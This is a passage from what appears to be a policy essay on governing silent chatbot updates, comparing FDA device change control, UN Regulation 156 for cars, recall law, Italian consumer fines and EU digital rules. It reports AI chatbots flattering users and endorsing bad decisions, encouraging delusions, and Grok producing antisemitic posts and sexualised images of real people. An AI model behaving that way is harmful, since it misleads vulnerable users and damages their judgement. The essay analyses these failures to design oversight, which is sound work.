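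Many people were angry that Facebook had tried to alter users' moods without telling them. The paper treated users' acceptance of the company's data policy as informed consent. *PNAS*, the journal that published it, later printed an expression of concern, noting that Facebook's methods might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. The journal also noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules for research on people.

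Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, thought much of this criticism was misplaced. Facebook already decided which posts people saw, and nobody knew how its choices affected them. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), she describes an "A/B illusion": people condemn a company for testing a practice on some of its users, but accept the same practice when the company imposes it on all of them without a test. The test exposes fewer people and may reveal a harm. If critics attack only the companies that run tests and publish the results, other companies will learn to test in secret or not at all.

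Meyer, Heck and colleagues looked for this illusion in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, people often rated an experiment that compared two policies as less appropriate than imposing either one on everybody. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn found instead in *Critical Condition* (2020) that people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked the worst policy in it. On this view, users were angry at Facebook mostly about the idea of making people sadder, and would have objected to that as a general policy too.

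Meyer's point fits the April 2025 update. OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users and then released it to everyone, which put far more people at risk than the test had. It would be odd to require consent for the test and nothing for the release. But her argument justifies only tests that could reveal the harm. OpenAI measured approval and use, which were higher for the sycophantic models in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so an A/B test of this kind exposes people to a risk without revealing much about it.

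The argument is also weaker when a company already has reason to suspect that one version is harmful. Comparing two acceptable tones on users who don't know about the test is easy to defend. It is harder to justify giving some users a chatbot that staff think may encourage delusions, even if the alternative is to give it to everyone, because the company can also hold it back. The company could first run scripted conversations with no real users, then recruit paid volunteers who agree to take part without knowing which version they will get. Volunteers may be less vulnerable than the users who most need protection, so some harms would appear only in a wider test. For that test, the company could tell users that such trials take place, let them opt out, exclude minors and decide in advance which results would stop the trial.

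Lawmakers could easily repeat the A/B illusion in a duty to assess changes by requiring consent and review for a trial on 1 per cent of users but neither for a release to all of them. A company in a hurry would then skip the trial.

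## Change control for medical device software

Companies that sell medical device software in the United States already have to decide, before releasing a change, whether it needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If it doesn't, they keep a record of the change. The FDA has published guidance on making this decision since 1997, so it has long dealt with the problem of judging whether a change matters before knowing everything it does. A duty to assess chatbot updates would raise the same problem.

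Many devices reach the market through a 510(k), a submission in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The maker needs a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", and for a major change in the device's intended use. The maker may not sell the changed device until the FDA clears it.

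### Which software changes need a new submission

The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) applies this binding rule through an advisory flowchart of four questions. The flowchart covers every software change, whether the company calls it a patch, a bug fix or a tweak.

The first two questions are whether the change only strengthens cybersecurity and whether it only returns the software to the specification the FDA last cleared. A change that does either rarely needs a submission. The third is whether the change creates or alters a risk of serious harm that existing safeguards do not control, or calls for a new safeguard against such harm. Serious harm here means death, permanent impairment or an injury that needs professional treatment. The fourth is whether the change could significantly affect the clinical performance on which the device's use depends.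 If the answer to either of the last two is yes, the maker usually needs a new 510(k), even if the effect would be an improvement.

The maker answers these questions by reasoning about the change, then runs its routine tests. If it decided that no submission was necessary and the tests give unexpected results, it must go through the questions again. A change that could significantly affect safety needs a submission even if it passes every test. This is a sensible way to sort changes because it checks the decision with tests the maker has to run anyway. Those tests would have exposed a fault like Anthropic's caching bug only if they had included an idle session.

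Two FDA rules are relevant to the April 2025 GPT-4o update. A maker that combines several changes must assess them together as well as separately, which OpenAI did not do adequately. The maker must also compare each new version with the last one the FDA cleared, so that small changes cannot add up to a large one without review. Under that rule, OpenAI could not have used the already sycophantic March version as its baseline unless the FDA had cleared it. The FDA also warns that "infrastructure" changes can unintentionally alter how a device works, as xAI and Anthropic both found with their own AI systems.

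A maker that decides not to submit a change to the FDA must still review, approve and document it, and keep its reasons on file. FDA investigators can demand these records. Under a rule that took effect on 2 February 2026, these duties follow ISO 13485, an international quality management standard. When the maker next submits a 510(k), it should also describe relevant smaller changes since the last one, so the FDA eventually learns of some changes it never had to approve.

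The exemption for restoring a cleared version would suit chatbots well. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o would have qualified, but its late-night edit to the system prompt might not have. The edit added instructions to reduce a known harm, and the FDA normally expects a submission for a change with that aim. OpenAI could have argued that it was only enforcing the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy. That argument would be stronger if the specification had set a measurable limit, since the FDA does not extend the exemption to fixes that require a maker to rewrite an ambiguous requirement. A company with precise specifications can therefore make repairs faster.

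Clearance is slow compared with the pace of chatbot updates. Under its user-fee agreement for 2023 to 2027, the FDA aims to decide 95 per cent of 510(k)s within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker to respond. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI changed the model behind its ChatGPT alias at intervals of 62 and 48 days. If each version had needed a 90-day review, the next would have been ready before the FDA decided on the previous one.

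### Getting permission for changes in advance

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* points out that US device law rests on judging a product at one point in time and expecting it to stay largely the same. That approach suits devices that rarely change better than software that its maker retrains every few months. To address this, the FDA uses predetermined change control plans, in which the maker describes future changes and their tests as part of a submission for the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new submission each time. The first plans date from 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022.

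The FDA's current guidance for AI is the August 2025 version of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. It keeps the three parts set out in the December 2024 edition.

The first part describes the planned modifications and the performance the maker expects from them. Staff can make these modifications by hand, or the software can make them automatically as it learns. A company whose software detects irregular heartbeats might plan to retrain it on more recordings to reduce false alarms. It could not use the same plan to start predicting strokes, because that would be a new use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a 2026 review, explains that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. By that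 standard, a plan for ChatGPT could hardly have covered the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will manage its data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update, with pass marks fixed beforehand. One example is Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, an update to Fibresolve had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original device. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that the software identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without it that the software clears. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The maker also had to compare the new version with the previous one in subgroups of patients and show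 that it was not meaningfully worse. Together, the fixed targets and the comparison guard against both a slow decline in performance and a sudden loss in one group.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the company will control the risks. The FDA Group's *Guidance Breakdown* notes that it covers the effects of each change alone, the cumulative effect and any interactions between changes, all measured against the original device. The FDA reads this assessment before it authorises the plan, and whether each update can be released then depends on later test results. The company so argues about acceptable risk once, before it has a popular new version it wants to release.

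Users learn about updates mainly through the device's labelling, which includes its instructions. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* says labelling should tell users that the device has a change control plan and what each update changed. The FDA can also require a maker to notify users if the device stops working as the plan intends. The journal article *Predetermined Change Control Plans* says the agency recommends a public summary of the planned changes, the tests, the pass marks and how users will be informed.

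Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues found that only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent, had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Of those plans, 83 per cent reported a modification protocol and 72 per cent an impact assessment. About three-quarters reported how the maker would notify users. Of the plans that did, 70 per cent relied on labelling or instructions, 33 per cent on notices in the interface and 18 per cent on release notes, and many used more than one method.

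The researchers could not identify the barriers. One may be the work involved. Lawyers at a 2025 conference warned companies not to underestimate the time a plan takes (Eglovitch, 2025, *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs*). A maker that expects only one or two important updates may find it easier to submit them separately. Chatbot companies make many more changes, so the same effort might become worthwhile sooner for them.

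### The European test of a "significant change"

The European Union also uses the term "significant change", but more narrowly, mainly for devices that still rely on certificates from before the current Medical Device Regulation. A maker can keep selling such a device for a transitional period only if it makes no significant change to the design or intended purpose. The old certificate does not cover a device changed in this way, which must meet the current rules in full.

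The official guidance on the term, MDCG 2020-3, therefore covers only these older certificates. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that makers of other devices handle changes mostly through their quality management systems, overseen by notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices in the EU. The FDA publishes one flowchart for software under a 510(k), whereas a European maker has to work out more with its notified body. The EU AI Act's exception for changes planned in advance resembles the American plans.

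### Why most chatbots are not devices

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, apart from some functions that Congress has excluded. Intended use depends heavily on how the maker presents the product, so ChatGPT doesn't become a device when someone asks it about a rash. The FDA also doesn't regulate many low-risk wellness products as devices. An app that offers company and help with stress can stay outside device regulation, while much the same app sold as a treatment for depression would need authorisation. If an edit to a chatbot's persona led more people to use it as a therapist, the product's label wouldn't change, and in most cases neither would its legal status.

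An FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by limiting the meeting to devices and excluding broadly available generative AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Michelle Tarver, who directs the agency's device centre, said the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of which used generative AI for mental health. Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* notes that the FDA does not regulate most AI mental health tools now available.

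The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records the committee's discussion of a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, named sycophancy as one of two major weaknesses of such systems. Members wanted close monitoring after release because the models keep changing. Several also thought it would help if labels gave information about the underlying model.

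Speakers disagreed about the wellness category. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a support app called Ash, argued that existing rules dealt with the main risks of low-risk products. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research replied that the categories overlap, because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Her argument is stronger for chatbots, since the maker's description of a product doesn't determine what users type into it.

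In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which proposes no new policy. The FDA wrote that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices" (quoted in Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). Covington points out that the paper leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices.

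For products that do count as medical devices, the FDA is thinking about changes in much the way a chatbot rule would require. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency recognises that changes to prompts and guardrails, as well as models, can alter a device. The agency is considering options for handling these changes that range from a record in the maker's files to FDA authorisation before release.

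The paper also warns that a device maker that builds on another company's model may find that the model has changed without its involvement. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that these models can influence a device's refusals and content policies, though device makers may have little information about the models. The FDA has suggested a voluntary scheme in which model developers would file confidential information with the agency, including commitments to announce updates. Innolitics, a consultancy, advises device makers to negotiate for fixed model versions and notice of changes. In 2024 it suggested that they could also rerun a performance test every night to detect unannounced changes.

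The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if monitoring afterwards were stronger. Innolitics supports this, arguing that a study before release tests one frozen version while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen had argued the opposite at the November meeting, saying that the FDA too often approves first and looks for problems later. Monitoring a persona only by tracking users' approval would repeat OpenAI's mistake.

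### A plan for a personality update

The table shows how a company could adapt such a plan to a chatbot's personality. Suppose it wants to make the chatbot warmer in several steps over a year. The reference version is the last one that went through a full assessment. The numbers are illustrative, and a regulator or the company would have to justify the numbers it chose.

| Part of the plan | Contents |
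|---|---|
| Planned changes | Up to six edits to humour, formality, sentence length and expressions of sympathy, through the system prompt or light training |
| Permitted range | Average warmth, as rated by independent readers, stays within 1 point of the reference version on a 10-point scale |
| Excluded changes | Reward signals, memory, routing, safety instructions, features that prolong conversations, and new uses such as therapy |
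| Sycophancy test | Each version has 2,200 conversations in each of four groups with simulated users who are about to make a bad decision |
| Pass mark | In every group, the company can show with 95 per cent confidence that endorsement of bad decisions has risen by less than 3 percentage points |
| Check for coldness | Support for users with good plans falls by less than 3 points, by the same method |
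| Stopping rule | The head of safety must block the update if any group fails, or if two of the expert testers object in writing |
| Release | Staff first, then 1 per cent of users for a week, 10 per cent for a week, and everyone |
| Rollback | The earlier version stays ready; if sampled conversations exceed the 3-point limit, all users return to it within 24 hours |
| Notice | A message in the app describes the change, with a link to both versions' test scores |

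The four groups are users who ask plainly, users who express sadness, users who state a false belief, and users in long conversations with memory switched on. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did worst with sad or mistaken users, which justifies the second and third groups. The check for coldness follows both the FDA's discussion paper and *FIGS*. Innolitics reports that the agency would count excessive refusals as failures and needless trips to the emergency department as harm. The agency also wants whoever grades the answers to be independent of the device maker and the model developer, even if the grader is a language model.

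The pass mark puts the burden of proof on the company, so it cannot pass a bad update by running too few conversations to detect the harm. Under the plan, a version passes in a group only if

(p_new − p_ref) + 1.645 × SE < 0.03

Here p_new and p_ref are the shares of conversations in which the new and reference versions endorse the bad decision, and SE is the standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance could have shifted it. With 2,200 conversations per version and a reference rate of 10 per cent, the standard error is about 0.9 points. To pass, the new version must endorse the bad decision in less than roughly 11.5 per cent of conversations. An update that makes no difference will pass in any one group about 95 per cent of the time and in all four about 80 per cent. An update that makes the rate 3 points worse in a group has about a 5 per cent chance of passing there. Testing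 the four groups takes 8,800 conversations per version, roughly twice the scale of Anthropic's automated investigations.

The fixed reference version stops small increases from adding up. Six updates that each added 2 points would raise bad endorsements from 10 to 22 per cent, but the second update would be 4 points worse than the reference and would almost certainly fail.

Such a plan could cover OpenAI's January 2026 edit, which made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. It could not cover the April 2025 update, which would have needed a full assessment because it changed a reward signal and the use of memory. The 24-hour rollback suits only a recent update. Once users have grown attached to a persona, the company should give notice before withdrawing it, unless the persona is doing serious harm.

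### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Fibresolve performs one task, and for most patients doctors can eventually establish whether its answer was right. A general chatbot has no defined use, and often there is no agreed right answer. If a user wants to leave a stable job to open a café, a frank adviser and an encouraging one might both be reasonable. The plan above avoids this difficulty by testing only plainly bad decisions, so a chatbot could pass while giving poor advice in the doubtful cases that make up much of ordinary life. The plan also tests only the groups its designers thought of.

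Generative AI has brought part of this problem into device regulation too. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz criticises the FDA's discussion paper for not explaining how makers should write the requirements that determine pass marks when outputs vary so much. She thinks the agency should have settled this before discussing how to test. The FDA proposes examining a device somewhat the way doctors are examined, by testing a range of skills and then watching it at work, since nobody can test a doctor on every possible patient. A company could examine a chatbot in a similar way, but medicine has professional standards for what a good doctor does, and no comparable standards exist for what makes a chatbot a good confidant.

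The FDA's threshold for harm would also leave out many of the effects that concern critics of silent changes. It could cover a chatbot that encourages a delusion, since that could easily lead to an injury that needs treatment, but not one that makes people slightly less willing to apologise, as the sycophantic chatbots did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. A rule for chatbots would need its own list of harms, and a test such as "could significantly affect how users think" would be much harder to apply than one based on injury.

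However, several of the FDA's rules don't depend on a defined use or a measurable outcome. A chatbot company can record every change and the reasons for it, assess changes in combination, and compare each version with a fixed reference. It can also return to an assessed version without asking anyone's permission. These rules would have helped in most of the incidents at OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and a company that already keeps good records could follow them with little extra work.

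The plans themselves are harder to transfer because they are a bargain. A device maker accepts a permitted range and fixed pass marks to avoid a new submission for each important change. Chatbot companies don't need anyone's permission, so a voluntary plan would only restrict them, and they would choose their own limits. Nicholas Jacobson, who led a trial of a therapy chatbot at Dartmouth, suggested to the FDA's committee that developers test their systems continuously while the agency audits the process. An auditor could check that a chatbot company had followed its plan, but someone would still have to decide whether a 3-point rise in bad advice was acceptable.

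## Rules for software updates to cars and phones

Carmakers and phone makers, like chatbot companies, can change a product remotely after people have come to rely on it. Under a UN regulation that the EU and Japan apply, an authority audits a carmaker's update procedure before approving the cars that will receive the updates. Phone makers need no such approval, but a consumer authority can fine them if an update does harm.

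### How UN Regulation 156 works

In Europe and Japan, a new model of car needs type approval. An authority checks an example of the model against technical regulations for things like steering and braking, and the maker may then sell any number of cars of that type. Remote updates undermine this system because they can change a car's software after the check. UN Regulation 156, which came into force on 22 January 2021, therefore sets rules for keeping updated cars in line with their approval (UN, 2021). It defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, "including a change of the configuration parameters". A similar definition for chatbots would cover a new default for reasoning effort as well as new weights.

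The carmaker first applies for a certificate for its software update management system, its procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. It must show the authority that it can identify every version of its software, work out which systems depend on one another, and protect updates from tampering. In Britain, the authority checks this through an audit that includes interviews with the people involved, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can check at any time whether the carmaker still complies, and can withdraw the certificate if it doesn't.

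The maker must then assess each update itself and record whether it will affect any approved system, whether it adds or alters functions, and whether the original test results still cover the car. If the update doesn't change the approved features, the maker can release it without seeking approval. Otherwise, the maker needs an extension of the existing approval or a new one.

Zastrow (2021), a regulatory expert at the carmaker Stellantis, gives an example about steering in the presentation *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System*. A car's approval covers steering software with identification number 0023. The maker writes a new version that affects compliance with the steering rules, and the authority extends the approval to cover it. The new version gets the number 0024, and the maker informs the authorities that cars already on the road may receive it. At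 a car's next periodic inspection, officials can check whether its software is authorised.

Inspectors can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. The carmaker keeps a register that links each number to exact software versions and to checksums, short codes used to check whether a file has changed. A chatbot company could keep the same kind of register for its system prompts. However, a carmaker only has to change the number when the approval changes, so a driver cannot use it to detect every update.

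The maker must keep a wider set of records for all updates, including those that need no approval. These records cover the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether the maker sought approval, how to install it, and confirmation that it passed its tests.

Before a car installs a remote update, its owner must be able to learn the update's purpose, any changes to how the car works, how long installation will take and which functions will be unavailable meanwhile. Afterwards, the owner must be able to find out whether the update succeeded and what changed. One notice can cover a group of similar updates, which reduces the problem of too many messages that Ferrario and Hatherley worry about. These rules do not give owners a right to refuse updates.

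The regulation also requires that a car can return to its earlier software, or to a safe state, if an update fails or is interrupted. This requirement does not cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car worse. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o after an update of that kind, so a rule for chatbots would need to define failure more broadly.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (2022) phased in these requirements in the EU. From July 2022 they applied to new types of vehicle whose makers update approved features after registration, and from July 2024 to all new types. Since 7 July 2026 they have also covered new complete vehicles of older types, except some built in stages.

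### The American system and Tesla's 2021 update

The United States has no type approval for cars. Makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator steps in when something goes wrong. A maker must file a recall notice within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about a safety defect.

In August 2021 the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. It had received several reports of Teslas crashing into emergency vehicles stopped on highways with their warning lights flashing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021). Without issuing a recall, Tesla sent some of its cars an update in late September that helped Autopilot detect such lights in the dark, alert the driver and change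 speed.

On 12 October, NHTSA (2021) told Tesla in a letter that any carmaker that uses a remote update to reduce an unreasonable safety risk from a defect must also file a recall notice. The agency asked which incidents had prompted Tesla's update and whether Tesla intended to file a recall and, if not, its technical or legal reasons. Tesla also had to assess whether the update would have changed the outcome of each crash under investigation. It had until 1 November to reply, and failure to answer fully could cost it up to $22,992 a day, to a maximum of about $115 million.

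The American rule applies to repairs, which a silent update can easily hide. The maker can send the fix at once and file the notice within the deadline, so the rule doesn't delay repairs. OpenAI could have met a similar rule in 2025, because it published its detailed account of the GPT-4o update on the fifth working day after deciding on the rollback. Anthropic would have been late in 2026 if the rule covered faults in the quality of code, because its post-mortem came nine working days after it fixed the caching bug.

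NHTSA's question about past crashes would also work well for chatbots. A company that changes its prompt after complaints could rerun the conversations that went wrong and report how many now turn out differently. This would show whether the edit fixed the problem and how serious the problem had been.

It is hard to decide what counts as a defect. A carmaker can present a repair as an improvement, and a chatbot company could do so even more easily, since no federal standard defines how often a chatbot may flatter its users. A company might also delay an improvement if releasing it would amount to admitting a defect. Because the American system applies after release, it would not have kept the April update from reaching users.

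### Italy's fines on Apple and Samsung

Italy used general consumer law, rather than a special rule for software, against harmful phone updates. In January 2018 its competition authority, the AGCM, opened cases against Apple and Samsung after consumer complaints and its own preliminary inquiry. It suspected the companies of offering updates without explaining the possible consequences, as part of a policy to get customers to buy new phones, according to the AGCM's *Proceedings initiated against Samsung and Apple for smartphone software updates*.

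In October 2018, the authority announced that some updates had caused serious malfunctions and significantly reduced performance, which led people to replace their phones sooner (AGCM, *Apple and Samsung fined for software updates that have caused serious troubles*, 2018). The companies had repeatedly urged customers to install updates on phones that could not adequately support them. Computerworld reports that the authority also objected that customers were not given adequate information or any way to restore their phones' original functions.

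Italy fined Apple and Samsung €5 million each over the updates, and fined Apple another €5 million for failing to explain how to maintain and replace batteries, according to The Next Web's *Italy slaps Apple and Samsung with a combined €15M fine* (2018). Computerworld called the fines economically negligible. They came about nine months after the cases opened, and many affected customers may already have bought new phones by then.

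A case about a chatbot would be harder to build. Apple and Samsung had to persuade people to install the updates, and that pressure was part of the offence. A chatbot company can change a model on its own servers without users' agreement, so an authority would have to rely more on what the company failed to tell them. Evidence would also be harder to get. Anyone can compare an updated phone with an identical one running the old software, but only the company holds a chatbot's earlier versions, so an authority would need the power to make companies keep them.

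### When a digital service may change

A chatbot subscription is a digital service, and the EU (2019) already regulates changes to such services in Article 19 of its Digital Content Directive. The article applies when a company supplies a service over a period and changes it more than is needed to keep it in conformity, which roughly means as good as the contract and the law require. The article therefore does not cover a repair that restores the promised quality, much as the FDA exempts a return to a cleared version.

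For any other change, the contract must allow it and give a valid reason. The company may not charge extra and must inform the consumer clearly. If the change does more than minor harm to the consumer's access to the service or use of it, the company must also give reasonable advance notice in a lasting form, such as an email. The consumer may then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or of the change, whichever is later. The consumer does not have this right if the company lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost and that version still meets the required standard.

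The timing rule is awkward for companies that change a service silently because, on a plain reading, the 30 days never start if the notice never arrives. A company also can't know whether it must give advance notice until it has estimated how much harm the change will do. Article 19 thus implies a crude impact assessment before release, though it doesn't require the company to run tests or write anything down.

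It is less clear what counts as a change. *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021), a law journal article, treats the meaning of "modification" as one of the questions the directive raises. Lowering the default reasoning effort fits the directive fairly easily, because users get a weaker service for the same price. A more flattering persona fits badly, because users can still reach the chatbot and may enjoy it more. The harm is to their judgement, and the users who most need to leave would be the least likely to do so.

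The option to keep the old version is more promising. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, users expected to feel less grief when they had that option. But a company should not have to keep offering a version that encourages delusions, and the directive allows it to withdraw such a version and let subscribers leave. A right to leave adds little for people who use the free version, since they can already leave.

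### One edited prompt under four rules

Suppose a chatbot company adds the line "Be encouraging about the user's plans" to its system prompt. The table shows what each approach would require if legislators extended it to chatbots. Article 19 already applies to chatbots for consumers in the EU.

| Approach | Before release | What users learn | If the line does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | Certified procedure and a recorded check; approval only if the line affects a regulated function | The purpose of the edit and what it changes | The authority can withdraw the certificate if the company broke the rules |
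| US recall law | No outside approval | Nothing, unless a recall follows | Recall notice within five working days |
| Italian consumer law | No outside approval | Enough to understand the likely effects | Possible fine after an investigation |
| Article 19 | A contract that allows the change and gives a valid reason | Clear notice, in advance if the harm is more than minor | Users may leave within 30 days if the harm is more than minor |

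Only the first approach requires the company to examine the line and record the result before anyone sees it. Even under that approach, an outsider looks at the line itself only if it affects a regulated function.

### Auditing the procedure

The most useful feature to borrow from the car rules is the audit of the maker's update procedure, which lets most updates pass without outside review. Because the certificate covers the company's method, the company doesn't have to predict future changes, as it would under a predetermined change control plan, which approves particular changes to one device in advance.

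A hypothetical company makes 200 prompt edits a year, and its staff classify 10 as needing approval. The regulator reviews those 10, and the company releases the other 190 with only an internal record. An auditor would also have to check that staff had classified the edits correctly. If 5 of the 190 should have gone to the regulator, a random sample of 20 has a 43 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has an 85 per cent chance. The audit therefore needs a fairly large sample, but it doesn't delay releases because the auditor reads past records.

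Such an audit would have been especially useful at xAI, where an auditor could have asked staff to try changing Grok's live prompt without a second person's approval and learned before May 2025 whether the review process could be bypassed. Three years between certificates seems too long for companies that revise their methods as often as Anthropic did in 2026. Regulation 156 partly deals with this by requiring makers to report changes that affect the certificate, and the authority then decides whether to check again.

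Legislators would also have to decide who does the auditing. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, Germany reported in March 2026 that problems with assessment and enforcement had arisen after one authority certified a maker's procedure and another approved its vehicles. Germany proposed that the same authority do both. In its comments, the UK warned of huge consequences for makers that deal with several authorities.

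An audit can also approve a procedure that reliably misses the problem. An auditor at OpenAI in April 2025, for example, would have had to notice that no release test measured sycophancy. Auditors of carmakers can refer to separate technical regulations that set out what steering and brakes must do. Chatbots have no comparable standards, so an auditor could hardly judge whether a company had chosen the right tests.

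### A fixed list of regulated functions

The list of approved functions would be the hardest part of the vehicle rules to apply to AI models. The EU's list includes steering, braking, speedometers and windscreen wipers. Each function has its own technical requirements, and engineers can usually trace which functions an update affects. An update that only made a car's voice assistant more flattering to the driver would probably affect nothing on the list.

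A line in a system prompt can affect every answer. If a regulator had listed hate speech and medical accuracy as regulated functions of chatbots, an engineer checking xAI's old instruction to reply like a human and be engaging would have seen no connection with hate speech. Yet xAI later blamed that instruction in part for Grok's antisemitic posts. A request for warmth would also seem unrelated to medicine, but Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more medical errors. Only testing would reveal these effects, so the list would not show which changes need an assessment.

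A list of functions is also slow to maintain, even for cars. In March 2021 Zastrow described adding software identification numbers to the relevant regulations as unfinished work. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) records that five years later delegates were considering a proposal to add software identification to 13 regulations, and that the carmakers' association OICA had doubted in February 2026 that adding the numbers to each regulation was worthwhile. Steering and braking changed little enough in that time for the list to remain useful, but a list of chatbot functions from March 2021 would predate ChatGPT.

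## Laws that attach duties to a changed AI service

The laws that already cover chatbots require a company to act when a change is "critical", "substantial" or "major", and mostly leave the company to judge whether its change qualifies. For cars, legislators can be more specific and list the parts that an update must not disturb.

### The Digital Services Act

The nearest thing to a mandatory pre-release impact assessment is Article 34(1) of the EU's Digital Services Act (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022). It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. They must assess the systemic risks of their service "and its related systems" at least once a year, and also before deploying "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

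The systemic risks include illegal content and threats to elections, fundamental rights and minors. They also include "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being", according to the text in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. A chatbot that encourages delusions fits that description. The Act is less clear about which changes need an assessment before release, because it defines neither "functionality" nor "critical impact".

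The company carries out the assessment itself. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request. It must also send the results to the Commission and its national regulator, and an independent auditor checks its compliance every year. The company can publish the results later, up to three months after it receives the audit report, and may remove confidential parts.

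The Act also requires a head of compliance who is independent of the company's operations, reports directly to its management body, and cannot be removed without that body's approval. At OpenAI in April 2025, such a person could have taken the testers' unease about GPT-4o to the board. However, the Act gives the head of compliance a right to warn but no power to block a release.

### TikTok Lite

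In April 2024, the Commission enforced the duty to assess new functions for the first time, after TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app gave users points for activities such as watching videos, and users could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission feared that the rewards would encourage addictive use, especially among children.

On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*. TikTok did not comply, so the Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and warned that it intended to suspend the rewards programme. By 24 April TikTok had decided to suspend it voluntarily, according to EEAS's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*. TikTok promised to withdraw the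 programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal, and the Commission made these promises binding on 5 August.

The European Commission (2024) described the duty as performing an assessment and submitting a report before launch. Article 34 mentions only the assessment, while Article 42 requires the company to send the results without undue delay once they are complete. In the Commission's reading, the company must file its assessment before release but doesn't have to wait for approval.

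In *Document related to the COMMISSION DECISION of 5.8.2024 Tik Tok*, a request for access to documents, Mateescu quotes the Commission's decision as mentioning a TikTok paper entitled "Critical Impact Risk Assessment", dated 31 March 2024. According to TikTok, the paper contained the results of a preliminary assessment made before the launch in the two trial markets. The Commission's complaint that TikTok had failed to provide a report could still be right if TikTok did not share the paper. The title suggests that TikTok had recognised that the launch might have a critical impact.

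The case ended with a commitment, so the Commission never had to rule on where the threshold lies. It was also an easy case, because the rewards programme was a visible new feature with its own name. A regulator would find it much harder to spot a new reward signal in a chatbot whose name and appearance stay the same.

### Grok's functions on X

The Commission's second case concerns the chatbot Grok. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X had Grok alter photographs of real people, including children, to produce sexualised images. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X, a designated platform. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok's functions into the platform, and whether it submitted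 an "ad hoc risk assessment report" before deploying functions with a critical impact.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that X produced three annual risk reports without mentioning or assessing Grok as a potential risk. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case. In its 2026 report, X acknowledges that AI features can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce. But it treats this mostly as a risk from content made elsewhere, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*.

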